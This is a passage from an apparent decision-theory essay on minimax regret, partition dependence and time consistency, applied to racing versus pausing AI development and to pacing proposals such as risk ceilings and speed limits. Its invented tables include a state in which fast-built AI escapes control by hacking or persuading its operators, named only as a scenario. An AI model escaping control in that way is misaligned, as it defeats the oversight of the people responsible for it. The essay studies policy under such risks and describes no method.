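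For the middle set of assumptions, the selected policy had a largest regret of 0.273 on the study's cost scale. Policies designed for the same climate model had largest regrets of 0.505 with a 1% rate, 0.919 with a 3% rate and 5.128 with a 7% rate. Doing nothing had a largest regret of 44.2. Underestimating the importance of the far future therefore led to much larger regret than overestimating it.

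DeCanio and colleagues, like Savage, see minimax regret as a possible compromise, in their case between people with incompatible values. Their results make this doubtful for people who favour high discount rates. At a 7% rate, the policy it selects is worse than doing nothing under all six climate models. With the least sensitive model, the policy's regret is 0.225, against 0.020 for doing nothing. A high discount rate makes all distant costs small, so people who use one seldom have the largest regrets on a common scale. They could fairly ask why their losses should be measured on that scale.

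The study's assumptions also avoid unbounded losses. It assumes that damage rises with the square of temperature, a form Weitzman had criticised because economists had chosen it mainly out of familiarity. DeCanio and colleagues left out a discount rate of zero because the calculation then has no solution, and used 1% as the nearest substitute. That lower limit works much like Weitzman's floor. If they had included 0.5%, the rule would probably also have selected a policy designed for a lower rate.

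### Ratios instead of differences

If differences become infinite, one can instead divide an option's payoff by the best payoff available in the state, and choose the option whose lowest ratio is highest. This is close to the relative regret that RDM analysts sometimes use. On the original table, racing scores 0/85 in S2 and pausing scores 0/80 in S3, so they tie with a lowest ratio of 0. In S4 the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

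Moving the zero of the utility scale doesn't change anyone's preferences, but it can break the tie in favor of either option. If we add 100 to every payoff, the lowest ratios are 100/185 for racing and 100/180 for pausing, so pausing wins. If we subtract 50 instead, the lowest ratios are −50/35 for racing and −50/30 for pausing, so racing wins.

Ratios make sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as money or the number of survivors. Someone who uses them for utility has to choose which outcome has zero utility. Extinction may be the most obvious choice, and it is the one that produces the tie.

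### Putting survival first

A decision maker could also assign no number to extinction, compare options by survival first, and use the other payoffs only to break ties. Chichilnisky's axioms don't give survival this absolute priority.

We can apply minimax regret to such a ranking by recording regret in two parts, preventable extinctions and points. The largest regret for racing is one preventable extinction plus 85 points, and for pausing it is one preventable extinction plus 80 points. The extinctions cancel, so the rule favors pausing. This removes the infinities, but a five-point difference again decides between two possible extinctions.

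Putting survival first is more useful when the decision maker has probabilities. They race if S3 is more probable than S2 and pause if S2 is more probable, as they would with a very large X. But any difference in probability would outweigh every other consideration. If pausing reduced the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, they would have to pause even if it kept billions of people poor for a century. Nordhaus's asteroid example counts against this rule as much as it does against infinite utilities.

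Decision makers might treat chances of extinction within one percentage point of each other as equal, but this can make their preferences cycle. Suppose three plans have extinction chances of 10%, 10.6% and 11.2%, and the riskier plans bring greater ordinary benefits. The second plan beats the first and the third beats the second, because the chances in each pair count as equal and the riskier plan has greater benefits. But the first beats the third, because its chance of extinction is 1.2 points lower.

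A simpler rule is to minimise the chance of extinction and ignore everything else. It gives the same answer on the running table whenever S2 and S3 have different probabilities. It also works with minimax regret when the probabilities are uncertain, because a chance can't exceed 100% and so the regrets stay finite. Suppose the probability of S2 is between 5% and 20% and that of S3 is between 8% and 12%, independently of each other. The chance of extinction could be up to 12 percentage points higher with racing than with pausing, but at most 7 points higher with pausing than with racing. Minimax regret then selects pausing because it has the smaller worst-case increase in the chance of extinction.

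This seems the most sensible repair for someone who cares overwhelmingly about extinction and can defend those ranges. They would still have to choose a period, because the option that is safer for the next ten years may not be safer for the next thousand. They would also have to accept that a war killing nine people in ten would count for nothing if the survivors could carry on.

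## Regret in staged decisions, 2005 to 2026

The decision maker in the preceding sections chooses only once. In practice, governments and laboratories would repeatedly decide whether to race or pause, as some options lapse and new evidence arrives. If they recalculate regret each time, they may abandon a plan even though nothing they have learned counts against it.

Decision theorists call people dynamically consistent if they still want to carry out their earlier plans when the time comes. Those plans can depend on evidence. For example, someone might plan to pause, but to race if a test shows that AI is safe. Racing after that result follows the plan, so they would be inconsistent if they then preferred to keep pausing.

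In *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (2011), Hayashi defines consistency by asking which complete plan a person would choose at each stage if that choice were final. The person is consistent if the answers agree. The questions have to be hypothetical, because someone who really made a final choice at the first stage would have nothing left to decide.

### When an option lapses

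The crash programme that changed the choice between racing and pausing can also change it over time. In the first year, all three options in the two-state table are available, and their largest regrets are 7 for racing, 9 for pausing and 12 for the crash programme. The decision maker therefore plans to race and turns down the crash programme, whose engineers leave for other jobs.

In the second year only racing and pausing remain, so pausing's largest regret falls to 6, while racing's is still 7. The decision maker kept these two options open in order to race, but now pauses, despite having learned nothing about AI safety.

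The computer scientists Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, explain procrastination in the same way. A student has two days before an exam that may be hard or easy. She can study on both days, play and then study, or play on both days. These invented payoffs meet their conditions:

| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret on day one | Largest regret on day two, ignoring the lapsed plan | Largest regret on day two, counting the lapsed plan |
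|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 8 | – | – |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

On the first day, a student plans to play and then study. On the second day, it is too late to study on both days, and if she compares only the two plans still possible, she plays again. If she still counts the payoff of 10 that she could have had, she studies as planned. A government that intends to race this year and slow down next year could likewise keep putting off the slowdown if it compares only the plans still possible.

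Regret in each state can be measured against the best payoff on the original menu or the best payoff among the options that remain. Halpern and Leung prove that when the original menu is the benchmark, someone who learns nothing new never has reason to drop a plan. Each plan's regret stays the same, so the plan that was best on the full menu is still best when other plans disappear.

They also show why ignoring lapsed options can't work in general. Suppose someone has turned down one option and has two left, which pay (1, 2) and (2.1, 1) in two states. If the rejected option paid (3, 0), the original plan was to take (2.1, 1). If it paid (0, 3), the original plan was to take (1, 2). Someone who ignores the rejected option faces the same choice in both cases, so either choice would break one of the two plans.

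### When news arrives

Hayashi gives an example in which news arrives as an option lapses. An investor can sell a share now, for a gain of 0, or hold it for one or two periods. In the first period, the price rises by 5 or falls by 7. In the second, it rises by 14 or falls by 4 if it rose in the first, and rises by 11 or falls by 9 if it fell. The plan with the smallest maximum regret is to hold the share for the first period, then keep holding it if the price has risen and sell it if the price has fallen.

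Suppose the price falls. Selling now gives −7, while holding gives either 4 or −16. If the benchmark includes only these two options, the largest regret is 11 for selling and 9 for holding, so the investor abandons the plan to sell and holds the share. If the benchmark also includes the lapsed option of selling at the start, which would have given 0, the largest regret is still 11 for selling but rises to 16 for holding, so the investor sells as planned. The news changed which outcomes were possible, but the reversal came from leaving the lapsed option out of the benchmark.

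If the benchmark is fixed and plans can specify a choice for each piece of news, news alone cannot cause a strict reversal under plain minimax regret. A plan's maximum regret is the highest of its maximum regrets after each possible piece of news. Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret after each piece of news therefore also minimizes maximum regret beforehand, although other plans may tie with it.

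This is no longer true when the decision maker knows something about the probabilities. Suppose a government has two advisers and will soon learn whether S1 on the running table is true, meaning that AI is safe and no other danger looms. Leaving out S4, the advisers' probabilities are:

| | S1 | S2: AI built fast escapes control | S3: another catastrophe strikes during a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
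| Optimist | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Pessimist | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The government will race if S1 is true, but it also needs a plan in case S1 is false. Racing then has a regret of 85 in S2, and pausing has a regret of 80 in S3. Before the news, planning to race has an expected regret of 6.8 for the optimist and 17 for the pessimist, while planning to pause has an expected regret of 1.6 and 24, respectively. The larger expected regret is 17 for racing and 24 for pausing, so the government plans to race even if S1 is false.

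The government then learns that S1 is false. The optimist now gives S2 a probability of 80%, and the pessimist gives it 40%. The largest expected regret is 68 for racing and 48 for pausing, so the government pauses. Every option is still available, and the government had planned for the possibility of this news. Before the news, the optimist had little influence because they thought both dangers were unlikely. Once S1 is ruled out, their view that S2 is much more likely than S3 determines the largest expected regret of racing.

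Hayashi proves that such reversals cannot happen if the set of probability distributions is rectangular, meaning that it includes every combination of one adviser's probabilities for the news with another adviser's probabilities after it. Here, the set would have to include a distribution that combines the pessimist's 50% chance that S1 is false with the optimist's 80% chance of S2 if S1 is false. The largest expected regret of planning to race would then rise to 34, against 24 for planning to pause, so the government would plan to pause and would carry out that plan.

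However, that combination gives S2 a total probability of 40%, twice the pessimist's figure and five times the optimist's. Giving weight to an opinion that neither adviser holds is a serious drawback, even though it would make the government consistent in keeping to its plans.

Halpern and Leung point out that sets of distributions can also make evidence useless. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 25% to 75%. If we update each distribution separately, the range is the same after 100 tosses, however many came up heads. They therefore give each distribution a weight and raise the weights of those that fit the evidence better. This lets people learn, but it doesn't prevent reversals by itself. In one of their examples, a student plans to study on the second day, but once she finds out whether the exam is hard or easy, she would rather play either way. Ruling this out requires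 a weighted version of the rectangular condition.

### Commitment, a fixed benchmark and backward planning

If the decision maker can bind themselves in the first year, they can commit to racing while the crash programme is still possible and keep the largest regret at 7. But they may then have to race even after learning that AI is unsafe. A commitment can include exceptions for new evidence, but only for evidence that someone thought of beforehand. Governments also find it hard to bind their successors.

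Keeping the original benchmark needs no commitment. The decision maker still counts the 13 points the crash programme would have scored if AI is safe, so the largest regret from pausing is still 9 and they race as planned. The objection is that two governments with the same options and evidence could then choose differently, only because one had once turned down a crash programme. The economist Mark Machina described the opposite view as "snipping" the decision tree at the present and throwing the rest away.

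Anyone who defends minimax regret as a measure of what a decision maker loses through ignorance faces a further difficulty. In the first year, a decision maker who doesn't know that AI is safe could miss out on the 13 points of the crash programme. By the second year that option has lapsed, and they could get at most 10 even if they knew. On that defence the benchmark should fall too, and the lower benchmark causes the reversal. It is therefore hard to justify the rule this way and also keep its choices consistent over time.

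Halpern and Leung suggest a compromise in which recently lapsed options count for more than those that lapsed long ago. For example, we could multiply the shortfall from the crash programme by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks each year. Racing's largest regret stays at 7, while pausing's is either 9 times the weight or 6, whichever is larger. The decision maker switches to pausing once the weight falls below about 0.78, so the compromise only delays the reversal.

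The remaining remedy is to plan backwards, which means predicting one's later choices and choosing the best first step given those choices. Hayashi shows how to apply this to regret, using only plans that the person will carry out. In the two-state table, the decision maker knows that they will pause if they let the crash programme lapse. They therefore compare the crash programme, with a largest regret of 12, with pausing, with a largest regret of 9, and let the programme lapse. They now predict their own behaviour correctly, but they give up racing, which had a largest regret of only 7.

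Backward planning can also have a much worse result. Suppose the crash programme would pay −1 instead of −5 if AI is unsafe. With all three options open, the largest regrets are 7 for racing, 9 for pausing and 8 for the crash programme. The decision maker would like to race, but they foresee that they will pause once the crash programme has lapsed. They therefore compare the crash programme's 8 with pausing's 9 and start the crash programme, even though it has the worst possible payoff.

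Krähmer and Stone (2005), in *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, also analyse how regret affects a series of choices, which they model as a game among the different selves a person could have been. They find that when payoffs are correlated over time, regret might make people too conservative or lead them to try to make up for missed opportunities.

Hayashi proves that no regret rule can avoid all these problems if the person ignores lapsed options. To be fully consistent, both when news arrives and when options lapse, they must then maximise expected utility at every stage after the first. They must also do so at the first stage if they learn nothing between it and the second. Someone who maximises expected utility and gives AI a 50% chance of being safe would pause in both years, with or without the crash programme. But this requires a probability, and people usually turn to minimax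 regret because they don't have one.

### Speed limits for new technology

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2024) look for consistency in a different setting, where a regulator oversees a firm that learns privately about a technology as it develops it. They assume that the regulator doesn't know what the firm might learn, and that the firm wants to develop the technology further than the regulator would, for example because the firm doesn't bear all the harm.

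The regulator wants the rule with the best guaranteed expected payoff, however the firm learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a fixed fee combined with a hard limit on development achieves this. Below the limit, the firm pays nothing extra to develop further, so it remains free to respond to bad news. If evidence persuades a firm this eager to develop that it should stop, the regulator would want to stop too.

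The limit deals with the opposite case, in which the firm is just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator would stop. A tax that rises steadily with development may not prevent this. If disasters are rare but extreme, each stage without one makes the firm a little more confident, and the expected harm to society can grow without bound.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add learning that occurs over time while the firm stays at the same scale. In their model, scaling up is irreversible and waiting delays the benefits. The best rule is then an adaptive speed limit, under which the regulator caps the technology's scale at each date and adjusts the cap as it learns. The 2026 proposals to pace AI development could take this form.

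In a simple invented example of this trade-off, a firm can scale up a technology in either of two years but can't scale it back. Each year at full scale is worth 10 to society if the technology is beneficial and −20 if it is harmful, and everyone learns which it is after the first year. If the technology has a 70% chance of being beneficial, scaling up at once has an expected value to society of 2, and waiting has an expected value of 7. But a firm that bears only a quarter of the harm expects 11 from scaling up at once and 7 from waiting. A cap of zero in the first year, lifted if the technology proves beneficial, prevents the firm from scaling up too soon.

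In general, the cap follows the path that the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself and used only its own information. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than direct control. A firm that knows more may choose to go slower than the cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this never lowers the regulator's expected payoff.

Many other rules have the same worst-case guarantee as the adaptive speed limit, but the regulator may later want to change them. For example, if a rule promises the firm a refund when it reaches the cap, the regulator would later do better to cancel the refund, because the firm would then be more willing to stop early on bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, at every stage, no replacement would leave the regulator at least as well off with every possible kind of firm and better off with some.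 If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee across both what the firm may learn and what it may want.

This doesn't solve the problem with regret. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge rules by their worst-case expected payoff, and the regulator and the firm start with the same probability that the technology is beneficial. The worst case covers only what the firm might learn and how it values the results. In the example, waiting is better than scaling up at once if that probability is below 80%, and worse if it is above. Two parties who put it at 70% and 90% would still disagree about the cap, and they couldn't use the theorem to settle it.

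The model also assumes that people lose benefits only while they wait. In S3, waiting leads to extinction, so people never get those benefits. The best cap in the model could therefore be too strict if another catastrophe is likely during a slowdown.

In the small example, a regulator could use minimax regret to set the cap without a shared probability. Scaling up at once has a regret of 40 if the technology is harmful, while waiting has a regret of 10 if it is beneficial, so the rule selects waiting. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof of consistency doesn't cover a cap chosen this way. A regulator who recalculated regret each year would again have to decide whether to count the options that had lapsed.

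## How the division into states changes the verdict, 1954 to 2022

Regret depends on which options are available, so losing an option can change the choice even when nobody has learned anything. Changing the table's columns can also change the choice. Each column is a state, and a partition is the way someone divides all the possibilities into states. Two people who agree about every possibility may still partition them differently. In the running table, a new partition can make the Laplace rule or minimax regret switch between racing and pausing.

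Someone can redraw the columns in three ways. Duplicating a state means listing it twice with the same payoffs. Merging means replacing several states with one. Refining means splitting a state into versions with different payoffs. In these results, bold marks the option that each rule selects:

| Partition | Average payoff of racing | Average payoff of pausing | Largest regret of racing | Largest regret of pausing |
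|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four states | **45** | 43.75 | 85 | **80** |
| S2 duplicated | 36 | **52** | 85 | **80** |
| S2 and S3 merged at even odds | **46.7** | 44.2 | **2.5** | 10 |
| S2 refined | 36 | **52** | 95 | **80** |
| S3 refined | **52** | 35 | **85** | 100 |
| S2 and S3 both refined | 43.3 | 43.3 | **95** | 100 |

### Duplicating, merging and refining

Suppose AI built fast could escape control either by hacking its way out or by persuading the people who run it. If the payoffs are the same in both cases, we could list S2 as one state or two. The Laplace rule gives S2 a total probability of 1/4 if we list it once and 2/5 if we list it twice, and the larger figure is enough to make pausing the best option under that rule. The minimax regret verdict doesn't change, because a repeated column adds no new regrets.

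Milnor made indifference to duplicates one of his conditions, and the Laplace rule's failure to meet it became the main objection to the rule. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Gustafsson quotes as a recent critic, asks why someone who knows nothing about the states should treat the copies as separate and equally likely. Someone who has probabilities for the states doesn't have this problem, because if S2 has a probability of 10%, its two copies share that 10%.

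Merging S2 and S3 is different because their payoffs differ, and the merging condition in Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem covers only states with identical payoffs. To merge them, we have to average their payoffs, which requires assigning odds to the two states. At even odds, the merged state has a payoff of 40 for racing and 42.5 for pausing. The two possible extinctions nearly cancel, so the largest regret left in the table is the ten points that pausing loses in S1, and minimax regret favors racing.

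Racing wins unless S2 makes up more than about 55% of the merged state. Minimax regret was supposed to work without such an estimate. We could avoid the estimate by recording only the merged state's worst payoffs, 0 and 0, or only its best, 80 and 85. Racing would win either way, but the table would no longer show that each option could prevent an extinction the other would not.

Refining instead divides a state into several. The payoff of 85 for pausing in S2 already covers many ways slower development might turn out. Suppose it is an average of 75 and 95. If we list those two outcomes as separate states, racing's largest regret rises from 85 to 95, and pausing wins by more. Now suppose the 80 for racing in S3 is an average of 60 and 100. Listing those outcomes separately raises pausing's largest regret to 100, and racing wins whether or not we also refine S2.

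Splitting a state into finer versions can never lower an option's largest regret, as long as the original payoffs are averages of the finer ones. Before the split, we compare the option with the alternative that is best on average, and afterward with the best alternative in each version. The best payoffs in each version average at least as much as the payoff of any single alternative, so the option's average regret over the versions is at least as large as its original regret. Its largest regret can't be smaller than that average.

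Closer study of S3 could therefore count against pausing even if it found as many disappointing versions as excellent ones and gave no reason to think that S3 is likelier or that AI would do more good there on average. Under both rules, dividing a danger more finely tends to favour the option that prevents it. If researchers divided S2 and S3 until each included a version where the rescued future was worth 100, both options would have a largest regret of 100 and minimax regret would rank them equally.

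### Gustafsson's theorem

It might seem best to insist at least on a rule that ignores duplicates. Gustafsson proves that such a rule must violate one of four other plausible conditions. His five conditions, which include Milnor's row adjunction and column duplication under other names, are:

- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
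- **Expansion consistency.** Adding an option does not change the ranking of the others.
- **Pairwise state symmetry.** Suppose there are only two options, and swapping the payoffs in two states turns one option into the other. If neither state is more probable, the options rank equally.
- **Strong statewise dominance.** An option that is at least as good as another in every state and better in at least one ranks higher.
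- **State-individuation invariance.** Splitting a state into two duplicates does not change the ranking.

The proof needs three options and only two levels of payoff:

1. In a table with two states, A pays (2, 1) and B pays (1, 2). By symmetry, they tie.
2. Duplicate the second state, so that A pays (2, 1, 1) and B pays (1, 2, 2). By invariance, they still tie.
3. Add C, which pays (2, 2, 1). By expansion consistency, A and B still tie.
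4. Compare B and C alone. Swapping the first and third payoffs turns one into the other, so they tie by symmetry. By expansion consistency, they also tie when A is available.
5. By transitivity, A and C tie. But C is better than A in the second state and equal to it in the others, so dominance ranks C higher. This is a contradiction.

Any rule that meets the other four conditions must therefore depend on the partition. Measuring payoffs better would not remove this dependence, because the proof uses only their order. The payoffs 1 and 2 could stand for extinction and survival.

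Gustafsson argues that the symmetry condition doesn't amount to the Laplace rule, because maximin, the Hurwicz criterion and minimax regret also meet it, and they don't treat states as equally likely in general. The two may seem the same because someone who assigned probabilities to the states would be indifferent in step 1 only if the two states were equally likely.

The Laplace rule avoids the contradiction by violating invariance, and minimax regret by violating strong dominance and expansion consistency. The philosopher Schwarz notes in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance* that other philosophers have argued that dominance need not hold for people who dislike risk, and that expansion consistency need not hold for people who are being polite. But he points out that neither objection applies to someone who cares only about their own immediate pleasure, so the contradiction remains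 for that person.

A defender of minimax regret has a reasonable answer to the theorem. If we discard dominated options first, the rule ranks A and B equally when they are the only options. Once C is available, the rule excludes A and keeps B and C. This violates expansion consistency, but nobody is worse off, because anyone who wanted A can have C instead.

This answer protects minimax regret only against duplicates. The result still changed when we merged S2 and S3 or refined S3, so a rule can meet the invariance condition and still depend on the partition.

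In *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, Pettigrew's conditions for weighting every ranked payoff seem to allow less freedom than he intends. One of them, summation, requires that if A ties with B and C ties with D, then A + C ties with B + D. Options paying (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie if the labels of the states don't matter. Adding (1, 0) to each gives (2, 0) and (1, 1), which must then tie too. They tie only if the best and worst payoffs have equal weights, as in the Laplace rule.

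### Looking for the right partition

If there were one correct partition, it would be harmless for the verdict to depend on the partition. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. Outcomes count as the same only if rationality requires everyone to be indifferent between them.

He says "possible" rather than "available" because the available options can change. Suppose only available options counted, and the only ones were racing and pausing. Escape by hacking and escape by persuasion would have the same payoffs, so they would form one state, S2. If someone then proposed cutting AI systems off from all networks, which would stop the hacking but not the persuasion, S2 would split in two, and the Laplace rule would switch from racing to pausing even if nobody wanted the networks cut.

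But if every possible option counts, almost any detail creates a new state, since someone could bet on it. Gustafsson accepts that the number of states would probably grow enormously. A possible bet on tomorrow's weather splits all four states into rainy and dry versions and leaves the averages the same, whereas a detail that belongs to only one state can change them. There may be far more ways to describe AI escaping control than AI behaving well, and under the Laplace rule, each description of an escape would strengthen the case for pausing.

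Schwarz has a simpler example of the same fault. Someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, can bet, for a £1 prize, either that the next raven will be black or that it won't. There are many more ways for a raven not to be black, so Gustafsson's version of the Laplace rule seems to recommend betting against black. Gustafsson could answer that 1,000 black ravens justify a probability, and his rule applies only where no probability is justified. That answer seems right about ravens, but it is less useful for AI, where tests and past incidents provide some evidence and his rule doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to stop counting states.

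Counting each option's possible outcomes instead of the states doesn't work either. In Gustafsson's proof, A and C each have possible payoffs of 1 and 2, so this method would rank them equally even though C dominates A.

Schwarz is more hopeful about the philosopher Roger White's idea of giving two possibilities equal probability only when the evidence is neutral between them. He adds that this is no longer a rule for ignorance, because it tells people to form degrees of belief and then act on them. In the choice between racing and pausing, asking whether the evidence is neutral between S2 and S3 is much the same as asking which is more likely.

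Sinn, who defends the Laplace rule, would average over the rival partitions. In his example, taken from Savage's 1954 book, an urn holds two white balls, two black balls or one of each. Treating these three cases as equally likely gives a probability of 1/3 for one of each. Counting "white, then black" and "black, then white" as separate cases raises it to 1/2. If there is no reason to prefer either partition, Sinn would give them equal weight, which makes the probability 5/12.

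On the running table, averaging the original partition with the one that duplicates S2 gives 40.5 for racing and 47.9 for pausing, so pausing wins. If we add a third partition that duplicates S3 instead, the averages become 44.3 and 43.6, and racing wins. The result of Sinn's method therefore depends on which partitions we include, and that choice can be as arbitrary as the choice of a single partition.

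### States that the table leaves out

A more systematic approach is to include one state for every way of assigning consequences to the options. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper, 2016) describes this canonical state space. If the only consequences are survival and extinction, racing and pausing give four states: humanity survives either way, only if it pauses, only if it races, or in neither case. These match S1 to S4, so the running table's partition is natural as far as survival is concerned.

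The table has five different payoffs, though (0, 80, 85, 90 and 100), so a complete list for two options would need 25 states. There, each option has every payoff in five states, so both have a best payoff of 100, a worst of 0, an average of 71 and a largest regret of 100. The options therefore tie under maximin, the Hurwicz criterion, the Laplace rule and minimax regret. They tie under any rule that ignores the labels on options and states, because swapping the two options only rearranges the columns.

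The canonical partition is about as neutral as a partition can be, and it gives no reason to race or to pause. A table can favour one option only after someone has left out some states or given them different weights. The running table leaves out 21 of the 25 states, including one where AI is safe and a delay makes the future better. There may be good reasons to leave that state out, but they are judgements about what is likely.

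Schipper uses Ellsberg's urn to show how much an omitted state can matter. People usually prefer a bet on "red" to one on "black", and a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", and no probabilities for the three colours fit both preferences. But suppose a player expects 30 balls of each colour plus one odd ball, and suspects that the experimenter would pay out on the odd ball only for bets on "red" and "black or yellow". The expected winnings are then about $34 for "red" and $33 for "black", and about $67 for "black or yellow" and $66 for "red or yellow", which fits both preferences. Few real players can have had exactly that suspicion, so it is a poor explanation of their choices, but it shows that whether a choice is inconsistent depends on which states the analyst lists.

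Even a state that no choice can affect may matter. In another of Schipper's examples, two options have these payoffs:

- a: 132, 0 and −36
- b: 36, 60 and −36

The decision maker considers two probability distributions, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is higher. This is a, with 24 against 20 for b. If we delete the third state and rescale the probabilities, the decision maker chooses b, with 48 against 44 for a. People who use this rule to choose between racing and pausing would therefore have to decide whether to list S4, even though everyone dies in it whichever option they choose.

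### When a choice survives several partitions

An analyst can still try several partitions and report whether the choice changes. In the earlier variation, where civilisation could recover from the catastrophe in S3, pausing has a payoff of 60 in that state. Pausing then ranks first under both the Laplace rule and minimax regret in all six partitions tried above, so the case for it no longer depends on whether S2 has one version or two, or on a five-point difference between rescued futures.

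Other partitions would still reverse the verdict. If we listed four versions of S3, the Laplace rule would favour racing by 60 to 59.3. If we merged S2 and S3, and S2 made up less than about 29% of the merged state, minimax regret would favour racing too. A critic could also add a single version of S3 in which civilisation never recovers and racing would have been worth more than 95. Minimax regret would then select racing even if S2 were refined, however unlikely the added version was.

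Dominance is more secure because an option that is at least as good as another in every version of every state stays at least as good whatever the odds and however those versions are merged. Neither racing nor pausing dominates the other while S2 and S3 are both possible. A choice that stays the same under several partitions therefore depends on the payoffs those partitions share, which here rest on the claim that people would recover from whatever happened during a pause.

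## Building a regret table for racing and pausing on AI, 2023 to 2026

The running table compares two options across four states, using invented payoffs. A table for the real decision needs the options that people have proposed, states that don't depend on which option we choose, and estimates of how each option would turn out in each state. By late 2026, published work was enough to fill in part of it. Most of the numbers still come from somebody's judgement, and changing one of them can reverse the choice between racing and pausing.

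### The options people have proposed

The alternatives to racing differ in who slows down, and by how much.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI did not sign it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In October 2025, the institute called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work, until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). A developer can also pause on its own, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks.

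In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes something between racing and pausing. He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains, he doesn't want to halt training. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and governments to seek a wider agreement later. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

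The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, is more specific. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, summarises its four possible rules for the leading developers:

- a temporary pause in improving the strongest systems, with all computing power going to customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%
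- a lag of, say, nine months before developers can use a new AI system for their own AI research
- a ceiling on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors

Gan adds a deadline to the ceiling that limits the danger from AI. The deadline sets how much later any stage of development may arrive than it would at full speed, to limit the chance that a rival will catch up.

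### Choosing the states

At least four unknowns matter: how dangerous advanced AI systems are, how much safety research helps, how rivals would respond, and whether AI would prevent some other catastrophe.

Each column of the regret table should describe how hard it is to make AI safe, and the payoffs should show how well each option would work at that level of difficulty. "AI turns out safe" would be a poor heading because that outcome depends partly on which option is chosen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful practice and moderate caution are enough, and thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. To represent both views,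 the table needs one column where an extra year of safety research helps a great deal and another where it achieves almost nothing.

A column for safety research that is half as productive as Gan assumes could also describe either of two states, which are easy to confuse. If the systems are still as dangerous as before, the chance of catastrophe at full speed in Gan's model rises from 75% to about 94%, because developers who race also do some safety research. If we instead keep that chance at 75%, we are assuming that the systems are less dangerous, by just enough to offset the weaker research. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points under the first assumption but raises it by 6.6 points under the second.

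Some important states may be missing from the table because nobody has thought of them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that this is a worse problem for AI than for medicines, where doctors already know what liver damage looks like and only need to learn how often a drug causes it. They suggest that teams write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each one. This would add columns to the table, but nobody could tell how many were still missing, so the largest regret we calculate would still cover only the states we had listed.

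### A ceiling, a deadline and an unknown

Gan, an economist, models the period between the first AI system that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months. A developer divides its computing power between improving its AI, safety research and serving customers. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later system:

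monthly hazard = [danger of operating the current system + danger of moving to a stronger one] × e^(−S)

The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Nobody knows how productive research is, meaning how quickly it adds to S. Gan measures productivity against a "fitted" value, at which a month of research with the usual 5% of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The regulator has to set the rules without knowing the true productivity, and wants to guarantee that the hazard stays under a ceiling and the delay lasts at most 12 months.

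Simple arithmetic shows when this is impossible:

1. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
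3. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the 18 months that development takes at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay.
4. If productivity is below 17.2/30 of the fitted value, or about 57%, no policy can keep both promises.

Gan then describes a policy that can meet both the ceiling and the deadline if productivity is a little higher. The developer spends a year entirely on safety research, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Because computing power doubles every six months, the developer can then match the original pace with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the rest also goes to safety research. The policy meets both limits if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. At this productivity bound, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

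Gan compares this with a 75% chance at full speed, but that figure assumes the fitted productivity. If productivity were only 69% of the fitted value, the same formulas would give a chance of about 88% at full speed, so a like-for-like comparison favours the policy even more.

Under the policy, customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The share is modest because computing power grows so fast that most of the value comes in the later years. But customers would receive nothing during the first 30 months, and it is hard to see how a company could keep raising money without any sales. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of initial research would reduce the loss to 4.1% of the five-year value. The chance of catastrophe would again be about 8%.

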